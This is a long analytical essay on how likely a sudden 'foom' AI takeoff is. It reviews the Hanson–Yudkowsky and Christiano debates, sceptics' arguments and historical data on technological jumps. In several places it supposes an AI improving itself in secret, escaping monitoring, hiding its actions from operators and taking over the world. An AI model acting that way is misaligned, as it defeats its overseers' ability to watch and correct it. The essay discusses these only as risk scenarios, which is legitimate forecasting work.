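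The figures for early growth are also weak. In *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson called the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor", and admitted that a single smooth forager era was a hypothesis. His dates for the next switch to fast growth have also changed. A 1998 abstract, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, put it about a century and a half away. In 2008 he thought that, by one way of counting doublings, it was already overdue. A later summary, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, allowed for "the next few centuries", a transition of roughly a decade, and doublings every few months or faster. None of these versions includes a lone AI that overtakes the world in a week, but a pattern this loose can't by itself justify putting the chance of such an event below 1%.

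### Models that explode and things that explode

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson compared Yudkowsky's "flatline or FOOM" argument to a bad business plan. During the dot-com boom, start-ups often showed investors sales forecasts shaped like a hockey stick, flat at first and then nearly vertical. Hanson imagined a firm that asks for a million dollars and defends its forecast by surveying many mathematical models of demand. Almost all of the models are either slow, in which case investors lose most of their money, or fast, in which case the firm soon makes billions. The firm argues that even a 0.1% chance of the fast case makes the investment a bargain, because with a payoff of $2 billion that chance is worth $2 million, twice the stake.

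The plan fails because it takes the odds of a takeoff from the models. Very few million-dollar investments have returned billions, and few nations or species grow a thousandfold. Explosive growth can occur in half of a space of models and still be rare in the world. A coherent story adds little evidence, since most new ventures have one. Suppose one venture in 1,000 takes off, and every one that does has a coherent story, as do 90% of the rest. A coherent story then raises the odds that a venture takes off from one in 1,000 to about one in 900.

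Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law of diminishing returns prevents such growth. Hanson replied that he had never said nothing explodes, only that finding models with an explosion in them is little evidence that one will happen. Hanson is right, because the dispute was about probability and a few successes show only that such growth is possible. Yudkowsky gave a better reply by listing what slows firms down: poor incentives, the difficulty of running large organisations, regulation and taxes. A single mind would face few of these, which is a reason to think the record of firms is a poor guide to AI.

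Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed over whether recursion was new. Hanson said growth theory is full of recursive loops. For example, cheaper transport widens markets, wider markets support more specialised firms, and some of those firms make transport cheaper still. Yudkowsky defined recursion as a new loop in which the end product of a chain of improvements changes the design of the process that began the chain. Hanson replied that transport met that definition too. There does seem to be a difference, since cheaper transport has never led to a redesign of transport engineers' minds, but we can't tell from Yudkowsky's definition how strong the new loop would be.

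The hockey-stick argument undermines high confidence in a fast, local takeoff that comes from surveying possible growth curves. It would justify a very low credence in such a takeoff only if AI projects belonged in the same reference class as ordinary ventures, which is disputed.

### One standard for both sides

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether Hanson's concepts passed his own test. Yudkowsky objected that past data usually fit more than one abstraction. His example came from endogenous growth economics, which tries to explain technical progress from inside the economy. In one influential model, new ideas come from combining old ones. If ideas combine three at a time, a hundred old ideas give 161,700 possible combinations, so there are soon more ideas than people to explore them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the model's predictions depend only on this surplus of ideas. Any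 other account of where ideas come from would fit the same data if it also produced a surplus, so the model's success is not evidence that ideas arise by combination.

He gave a blunter example from that autumn's financial crisis. Banks had used industry-standard models in which house prices could not fall.

Hanson answered that he asked only for researchers to vet abstractions, though Yudkowsky kept talking about verifying them. As an early and crude example of the approach he favoured, he offered his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an unpublished paper from 1998. It starts from a standard model in which productivity rises with practice, and adds machine workers that become cheaper as computers do. Yudkowsky objected that none of these machines thinks faster than a person. He then asked how many new assumptions it takes to turn a vetted model into an unvetted one, and whether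 Hanson could say his criterion "aloud for all to hear". Hanson explained particular modelling choices but never stated a criterion. Yudkowsky thought that experience constrained his own equation, for engineers who run on the chips they design, at least as well as it constrained Hanson's model, and perhaps better.

Yudkowsky won this exchange. Parts of Hanson's paper had a long track record, but nobody had seen an economy staffed by machines. A forecast is only as well tested as the extrapolation it relies on, and this applies to monthly economic doublings as much as to foom.

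Holding both forecasts to the same standard lowers confidence in both, and in Yudkowsky's more, so foom still isn't a safe prediction. Hanson's forecast of explosive growth requires machines that can replace most workers and factories that can make them quickly. Foom requires an AI that keeps improving itself rapidly, inside a project whose gains don't leak out. Yudkowsky objected that if Hanson rejected every untested idea about redesigned minds, there would be little left to discuss, and the discussion would ignore what might be the largest factor in the future. That is a good reason to investigate the untested ideas, but not to be confident in them.

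### "What core argument?"

In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December, Hanson wrote that a real economy has dozens of factors, many of which speed one another up, yet it nearly always grows at an ordinary exponential rate. He argued that a theorist can easily derive growth to infinity by picking two of these factors and leaving out everything that slows them down. In a real foom, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than all the muting effects combined. He also noted how few AI researchers shared Yudkowsky's view, and asked why Yudkowsky couldn't tell the rest what he knew, if he knew something they didn't.

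Three days later, in "What Core Argument?", he guessed that an AI that went from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Twenty orders is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours, whereas the fastest doubling time in his own forecast was a week.

Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He expected an AI to reach the critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular manufacturing, and improve further after that. Two to six orders is roughly seven to twenty doublings, so if they took a week, each would last between about eight hours and a day. These figures narrow the gap between the two men considerably, but even a day per doubling is seven times faster than the most extreme growth Hanson thought history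 supported. The two were also measuring different things. Hanson meant total capacity, something like economic output, and reasoned that anything able to overpower ten billion people must have about ten billion times the capacity of one person. An AI with a decisive weapon would not need to out-produce the world, so his twenty orders are probably too many.

Yudkowsky also said that human thought has so many visible flaws that correcting them would make an AI much more capable than us. He guessed that science could do its thinking a thousand times faster without red herrings, silly ideas people won't give up and bathroom breaks. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The flaws are decent evidence that abilities above the human level are possible, but much weaker evidence of how quickly anyone, human or machine, could achieve them.

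The next day Yudkowsky posted "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions. He deliberately left out his reasons, which he said the two could discuss once the positions were clear. He claimed, among other things, that a well-designed mind would need far less data and computation than a human one, and that intelligence depends mostly on a few deep insights into its design. He had argued for many of these positions elsewhere, sometimes at length, but he did not explain in the list why he expected a series of such insights to arrive within weeks.

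### What Hanson has said since

Hanson kept his view through the following decade of progress in AI. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. People would know more later, and no argument he had heard had convinced him that waiting would do too much harm. In *Foom Update* (2022) he compared the problem to trying to work out in the year 1000 how to control cars or international courts. Control depends on details, so people have usually worked it out once they had examples. Waiting for examples is sensible if the early ones give some warning, but it would not help against foom, which would leave hardly any time to respond after the first worrying example.

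In a 2023 essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*, he made the argument from rarity more explicit. He said that three things are each quite rare: very lumpy advances in technology, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project long keeps secret. Foom needs all three at once. A commenter objected that the first two are likely to occur together, because an ability to improve itself could make an AI's progress both broad and sudden. That would raise the chance of getting all three. For example, if each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. If the first two always came together, it would be 1%.

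In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity. Hanson put the probability below 1% because he thought several conditions would all have to hold. An AI would have to improve itself by many orders of magnitude, escape monitoring, and become broadly capable. It would have to act on its own goals, stop serving its makers, and have values that had drifted from theirs. Other AIs would have to fail to notice or resist. Shapira noted that seven independent conditions at 50% each have a joint probability below 1%, but objected that these conditions aren't independent. He argued that an AI that had already improved a millionfold and wanted to hide would probably have escaped monitoring too. Hanson replied that Shapira would then have to say what common cause made all the conditions happen together.

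The request was fair. Shapira answered that one general ability, finding plans that reach a goal, might grow very quickly, but Hanson doubted that anyone could separate such an ability from everything else that makes people and economies capable. Hanson's "below 1%" was his estimate in 2008 of the chance that a single AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, but in 2024 it was his estimate of the chance of human extinction. Three of the seven conditions concern the AI's goals and whom it obeys, and foom could happen without them. The other four, at 50% each, multiply to about 6%.

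Hanson watches the share of jobs that machines take for signs that he should change his mind. He thought it "not at all crazy" that people would still do some jobs better in 2100, but said he would look closer if the rate of automation and the revenue of the companies supplying it rose markedly. Shapira thought a takeoff might be well under way before it showed up in those figures. When he pressed Hanson on whether the same method would have missed the rise of humans, Hanson admitted a lot of uncertainty but asked how it added up to a 50% chance that everyone dies within a generation. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that estimate or one below 1%, which is why Hanson needs the list of conditions.

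### Two sceptics who don't rely on growth eras

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. One slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the others run. Physical resources run out. Enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in computer chess. He then argues that the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, don't overcome these doubts.

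Much of this part of the paper concerns the burden of proof, and someone can fail to meet that burden and still be right, so it counts only against high credence in foom. The evidence about diminishing returns also makes foom itself less likely, because foom requires rapid, sustained acceleration. How much less likely depends on whether the supply of researchers grows fast enough to compensate for harder problems, and an AI that can do research might add to that supply very quickly. Diminishing returns of the size seen in the past are compatible with either outcome, so they justify lowering one's credence, but not to almost nothing.

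In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own delays. Hospitals, for example, are rightly slow to let software make dangerous decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people and organisations to remain in control.

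Their strongest evidence is about adoption, but it has little bearing on a takeoff inside one laboratory, because a project whose AI improves itself in secret doesn't have to wait for hospitals to buy the product. Their doubts about superintelligence are more relevant. If capability is a collection of separate skills, and turning skill into power requires trials, money and permission from other people, then an AI could improve very quickly at writing software without overpowering anyone, which would support a low credence in foom. But nobody has tested these claims on a very capable mind, so by Hanson's standard they deserve caution too.

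Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree sharply with Hanson. He expects the economy eventually to double every few months or faster once machines can replace workers, while they expect even very capable AI to spread at the pace of institutions. These views can't both be right about the same technology, so their probabilities add. Someone who gives each a 40% chance has at most 20% left for everything else, including foom. This makes it reasonable to think foom unlikely without being sure which sceptic is right, but getting from 20% to Hanson's 1% would take far more confidence in the two views than is justified so far.

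## The case for a fast but continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could transform the world within a few years, and with Hanson that it probably won't do so in a single leap. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", he argued that each very powerful AI will follow a slightly weaker one that has already changed the world a great deal. He thought he disagreed with believers in foom mostly about the period before superintelligent AI. He expected weaker AI to have already thrown the world into upheaval by then, while they expected a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain an overwhelming lead.

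### Four years before one

Christiano made his forecast testable by stating it in terms of world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that there would be a complete four-year interval in which output doubled before the first one-year interval in which it doubled, and a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He called this a "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with foom, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, nearly seven times today's rate.

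Christiano meant the threshold to be more abrupt than anything in history, but AI Impacts found precedents between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the time people took up farming. In these cases, output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He doubted the figures, which are mostly population estimates.

Yudkowsky raised a more serious objection in a long written exchange with Christiano about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He said he expected growth of about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought regulation would keep all but the most powerful AI from having much effect on the economy, and pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it. If he is right about regulation, AI could improve quite smoothly inside laboratories and the world could still fail Christiano's test. The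 chance of failing the test is therefore higher than the chance of foom.

Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In an online discussion, Christiano put the chance of a one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%. He did not think these figures showed much confidence, since he gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one with no singularity at all. But even 10% is more than ten times Hanson's estimate, and Christiano is the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff.

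### How quick a continuous takeoff could be

A takeoff can be continuous and still fast, just as Mount Everest is steep even though every point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. Alexander uses this comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* to introduce a model by the AI forecaster Tom Davidson, in which progress depends heavily on computing power. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. Only this last stage counts as takeoff in the strict sense, so Davidson, a gradualist, was forecasting a takeoff of a year or less.

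A central estimate of three years for the earlier stage also leaves a fair chance of something much quicker. If a forecaster with this estimate gives about a two-thirds chance to a figure between one year and nine, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she gives a 16% chance to less than one year, 68% to less than five, and about 5% to less than six months. These odds come from the assumed spread and are not Davidson's, but someone who expects three years would need a very narrow spread to rule out a few months.

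Progress in Christiano's picture can speed up just as sharply without a jump at any step. He guessed that when AI's output matched that of people, its impact would take about a year to double, and he thought estimates of weeks were far too short. He also described AI research accelerating through doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If that pattern continued, ten doublings would take just under two years, with nine of them in the second year. Even infinitely many doublings would fit within 24 months, just as those of Yudkowsky's software engineers fit within 36. Physical limits would end the sequence at some point, and the doubling times might not shorten at all if research gets harder quickly enough.

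### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform growth and military power almost as much. He points to investors' incentives. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform it, because the investors would have collected half a year of enormous profits.

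Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would have nearly the same effect. An hour before Fermi's pile reached the critical point, there was an almost critical pile. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used mostly existing techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go. A year before Bitcoin, nobody released a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that was sure it could hide all of them could act.

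Christiano replied that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been working. He expected powerful AI to come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, so the easy improvements would be gone. He thought that if some AI could foom in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if developers went from having spent $100 billion on research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

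The claim about nearly equal effects is the weaker part of Christiano's case. It holds for technologies whose value rises steadily with quality, but not for those that are useless below some threshold. Heavy investment makes it more likely that someone sells a weaker version first, but only if a weaker version is worth selling. The claim therefore depends largely on whether intelligence has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky thought human evolution showed that it does.

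### Chimpanzees and people

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about seven million years ago. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. He also tried matching the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the decades since AI research began in 1955, which makes seven million years equivalent to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would fail Christiano's test. He called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

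Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. A chimpanzee's tasks have little to do with science or building on others' knowledge, so evolution could pass over simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both. Evolution doesn't select for traits that will only be useful later, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less than their group does from passing on knowledge. Once evolution did favor these skills, they could improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful throughout, so he expected usefulness to rise steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up, but most companies never make that mistake.

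Christiano also argued that the more plausible his explanation is, the less the human case can show that intelligence is jumpy. Suppose that a leap like ours was bound to happen if intelligence is jumpy, and that it happened under smooth progress only if his explanation is right. If the explanation has a 50% chance of being right, the leap can at most double the odds that intelligence is jumpy, so someone who thought this 10% likely should move to about 18%. If the explanation has only a 10% chance, she should move to about 53%.

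In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tried to judge how plausible the explanation is. He split Christiano's argument into two claims. He gave 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Ngo stressed that his figures were very rough, and said the exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

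He doubted the first claim partly because culture may be nearly useless to an animal that copies badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about ten learners on average, because 1/(1 − 0.9) is 10. At 95%, the chain is about twenty learners long. The same formula applies to Fermi's reactor. A modest gain in memory or social skill could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, even if evolution had been selecting for it all along. Ngo put a 40% probability on low usefulness being the main reason other animals lack advanced culture, 45% on a lack of selection for it, and 15% on its being too complex for them to acquire.

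Ngo doubted the second claim because researchers overlook things too. AI researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early versions. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* disputed Ngo's treatment of the first claim, arguing that humans did evolve, so the simple changes almost certainly existed, and the question was whether people would fail to find comparable ones. On that view, Ngo's combined figure should be close to 30%.

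The blogger tristanm argued in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* that the human case is weak evidence for jumps, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Evolution takes small steps, so a rapid rise in ability suggests that small design changes can sometimes bring large gains. AI developers also mostly optimise for measurable substitutes, such as skill at a game, rather than for intelligence itself. One commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting for general intelligence only very late, and then made fast but continuous progress.

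Yudkowsky agreed that the curve might look different when people are deliberately trying to build general intelligence, but he thought the human case was still evidence about which designs are possible. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains could also build nuclear plants. Because natural selection had added relatively few genes to an ape, he argued, a small change in design must sometimes bring a very wide range of new abilities. He thought Christiano's view required an unusual coincidence, in which someone builds an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, but nobody can find a design general enough to improve itself during those four years.

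This is a good argument that a jump is possible. It is weaker evidence that one is likely, because we can't infer from a single undirected lineage how many useful intermediate designs a deliberate search would find. Quintin Pope also points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that, without culture, animals can pass information to the next generation only through their genes, and whatever they learn dies with them. If our ancestors pulled ahead largely by escaping that limit, AI may have no equivalent leap to make, since developers can already copy everything a trained system has learned.

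### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano also points out that most technologies have improved without large jumps. The fullest test of this is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). The researchers began with inventions that might have caused jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then looked for related quantities with usable historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

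They measured each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed since the previous data point. They counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least a hundred years "large", and used their own judgment to decide whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be meaningful.

The 38 trends studied included 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of them large. Excluding jumps with unclear earlier trends leaves 14 large ones, in 12 of the trends. Ten events caused these 14 jumps.

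| Event | Quantity | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
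| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military load | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military load | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that thresholds explain several of these jumps. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had that range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Someone who had watched rockets improve could have forecast the jump from intercontinental missiles, because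 a missile must travel very fast to fly between continents. Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for Yudkowsky's view, and they combined a threshold with newly discovered physics and enormous spending. Other jumps mattered little. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, ran at a loss for years.

The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the count of jumps depends on the assumed trend. The ship was a jump of about 400 years if ships would otherwise have grown linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if their size was already following an accelerating curve. A forecaster who already expects AI progress to accelerate will likewise see fewer jumps in it.

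Because the researchers looked for jumps, AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Even so, about a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, and at that rate a typical AI measure would have about a 1% chance of one over ten years. On average, 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps, and at that rate a measure with fifty new points would have about a 50% chance of at least one. AI developers report results often, so the base rate for AI could be anywhere between these figures, depending on whether the chance of a jump grows with time or with the number of attempts.

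There is little evidence about sudden jumps in AI. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition from AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 competition and helped persuade researchers to take up the method, but it had only two earlier years of data for comparison. Ngo suspects that jumps could become more common. People design most technologies in detail, but modern AI gets most of its detail from a training process that developers understand poorly. A new idea that makes better use of computing power could also produce a much larger jump if researchers find it only after computers have become far more powerful. He thinks a better comparison would be with fields whose main input was also becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing.

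The rate is also for jumps in single quantities, whereas foom requires a sudden rise in nearly every ability that matters for power, inside one project, so the rate may overstate the chance of foom. It may also understate it, because a sudden jump equal to ten years' progress in AI might be enough to give one developer a decisive lead, and AI Impacts would count that as a moderate jump at most. Nobody knows the size of either effect. The study is evidence against high confidence in a jump, since two-thirds of the trends had no large, clear one even though the researchers picked trends where they expected jumps. But it can't support a probability as low as 1%.

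### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano thought that if AI could go from harmless to overwhelming in one step, as Yudkowsky argued, some ordinary AI products should also go from worthless to extremely valuable in one step. In their 2021 exchange, he offered to bet on developments up to 2025 and proposed Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, as a test. He expected its value to rise quickly to something under $10 million a year, then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

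Yudkowsky's view of regulation was one obstacle. He thought someone could come out of nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but he didn't expect anyone to do so with one that earned a fortune, because governments and large organisations would be too slow to allow it. Christiano said this had changed his understanding of Yudkowsky's position more than anything else in the conversation. They also disagreed about what to measure. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, but Yudkowsky doubted this was relevant to anything important. Yudkowsky was more confident about a later stage, when AI had risen out of what he called the atmosphere and the turbulence had subsided.

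Yudkowsky later gave a simpler explanation. He expected business as usual until the world abruptly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would end it gradually, so both were likely to forecast the next few years by extrapolating current trends. They eventually found one clear difference in their forecasts, over how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

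Christiano replied that someone whose view makes no different predictions can't claim credit when events seem to fit it. He also suggested a way round the problem. If Yudkowsky gave 20% to each of five startling developments and Christiano gave 5%, and none of them happened, the results would favour Christiano by a factor of about 2.4 (0.95⁵ divided by 0.8⁵). That would be modest evidence about who understands current AI better, and weaker evidence about takeoff. Without a test like this, Yudkowsky's confidence in foom has to rest on his causal argument alone, not on success at forecasting ordinary AI news.

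Christiano was more willing to say what would prove him wrong. He said he would be wrong if AI were building structures around the Sun by 2025, or if human gatekeepers always prevented it from doubling the overall speed of AI research. He also thought that, even on his own assumptions, a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

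## Would the same reasoning have misled earlier forecasters?

Yudkowsky and Christiano found little to bet on in the near future, so the obvious remaining way to test the argument for foom is to look at the past. A retrospective test applies a form of argument at an earlier date, using only what people knew then, and compares its forecast with what happened. If reasoning like Yudkowsky's would have led people in 1962 or 1982 to expect an explosion that never came, he has less reason to be confident in it now. The test also applies to Hanson, who has less reason to put foom below 1% if reasoning like his would have led observers to dismiss explosions that did come.

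To run the test, a forecaster first writes the argument down in words that would fit any era, so that she can't adjust it later. She then picks a date, works out what the argument implies using only what people knew then, and checks the outcome. Writing the argument down is the hard part, because Yudkowsky's case comes in two versions. On the plain feedback argument, when a process starts to improve whatever drives it, we should expect a sudden rise that leaves everyone else behind. On the more careful threshold argument, we should expect a runaway process only if k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, is above 1. The plain argument can easily fail the test, but the threshold argument fails only if a forecaster of the time would have estimated k and got it wrong.

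### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Hanson opened the 2008 debate (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it wants millions from an investor to improve them in private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had much lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

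He then named the person who came closest to trying it. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including the people who design computers. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood early on that computers could speed up their own development, he knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he had a skilled team to build them. Someone applying the plain feedback argument in 1968 would have predicted that this team would pull far ahead of everyone else. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. His ideas spread around the world, but the tools didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

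Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, so the false alarm comes from the argument, not from anything he claimed. Hanson doubted that a few missing insights had held Engelbart back. He thought that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart little, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

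Yudkowsky found the comparison between a mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He replied that most of the work of thinking happens in parts of the brain that software doesn't affect. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's mental effort went into struggling with the typewriter, his word processor would bring a 2% improvement instead of the 20% he expected, and hardly any of that would help him design the next word processor. A small team also gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, tools that make it 50% more productive speed up its progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

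Hanson objected that modern computers surely make office workers more than 10% more productive, the figure Yudkowsky had offered. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that people can reinvest in making better tools matter here. He is probably right about that, and his explanation of why Engelbart's loop was weak is convincing.

It is less convincing as a defence against the retrospective test, because he was explaining the failure forty years later. He also thought Engelbart had shared a mistake common among AI researchers of the time, that intelligence is mostly symbol manipulation. A forecaster in 1962 who used the best available theory of thought to estimate k would therefore have put it much too high, and the threshold argument would have led to the same false alarm as the plain one. In its favour, a forecaster in 1962 could have noticed without any theory of thought that a small team bought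 its computers and electricity from other people, which was a good reason to doubt that the team could leave everyone else behind.

### Eurisko in 1982

Lenat's program Eurisko, which could rewrite its own rules of thumb, is a harder case for Yudkowsky. Lenat started work on it in 1976 and said that nothing good came of it for the first five years. Much of the difficulty was storing the rules in a form the program could alter without breaking them. In July 1981 Eurisko won the Traveller championship in San Mateo, California. As Johnson (1984) reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, players had to design a fleet for no more than a trillion imaginary credits, under hundreds of pages of rules. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them stationary and lightly armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 after finding that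 a player could destroy his own ships. Officials then said they would abolish the competition if it won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program.

By the summer of 1982, Lenat's self-modifying program Eurisko had twice beaten human players at a very complicated game, and Lenat was also using it to design computer chips, on which better programs could run. Yudkowsky later described its feedback loop as more closed than any before it. It is hard to think of an earlier case in which the plain feedback argument would have pointed a forecaster more clearly toward an explosion. But Eurisko ran out of improvements, even though Lenat had helped it discard bad rules, and he couldn't push it any further.

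Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, but Lenat thought it lacked knowledge. He had found it frustrating to write down everything Eurisko needed to know about each new subject, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had not said why it was wrong. The disagreement matters for foom because, if Eurisko lacked only insight, a program that had it might improve very quickly. If it lacked knowledge, its successors would first have to acquire a great deal of it, which takes time, and other projects could acquire it too.

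Yudkowsky also said that nobody should have been surprised, since Eurisko did not begin with human-level intelligence. That is true, so Eurisko's failure is not evidence against a forecast about what happens after AI reaches human level, but it also means that no past cases support the forecast.

Yudkowsky gave another example himself. People routinely use computers to make better computers, for example to help design chips. Yet by 2008 no group or country had turned an early lead in computing into a lasting one and taken over the world. Computing had no period like the few years after 1945 when only the United States had atomic bombs.

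### Good's and Moravec's dates

Good first guessed that the intelligence explosion would start in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he had no doubt that an explosion would follow. Anyone who agreed with him on both points should have put the chance of an explosion by 2000 at about 50% or more.

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecast on the falling price of computing. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second, and expected humanlike performance from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations a second in the early 2000s. Moravec was right about the hardware, but no machine in 2010 could do most of what people do.

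These forecasts were wrong about when human-level AI would arrive. Good's claim about what would follow is untested, because nobody has built his machine. But high confidence in a foom by some date requires confidence in both the date and what follows, and Good and Moravec, two very able people, expected human-level AI too early. Their record is a good reason to distrust early dates, and only a weak reason to doubt that AI could improve quickly once it reaches human level.

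### Explosions that the trend would have missed

Yudkowsky used his own historical cases to show how trend-following fails. For about nine billion years after the Big Bang, he wrote, nothing much happened. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass on whatever made them last. Then a molecule appeared that could copy itself. If such a molecule had a one in 10³⁰ chance of forming by accident and then made ten billion copies, the pattern would still be extremely rare, since ten billion times 10⁻³⁰ is only 10⁻²⁰. In Yudkowsky's account, the important thing was that some copies contained errors. A few of these errors made better copiers, whose own errors led to better ones still. Nothing in the previous nine billion years would have led an observer to expect complex life such as squirrels.

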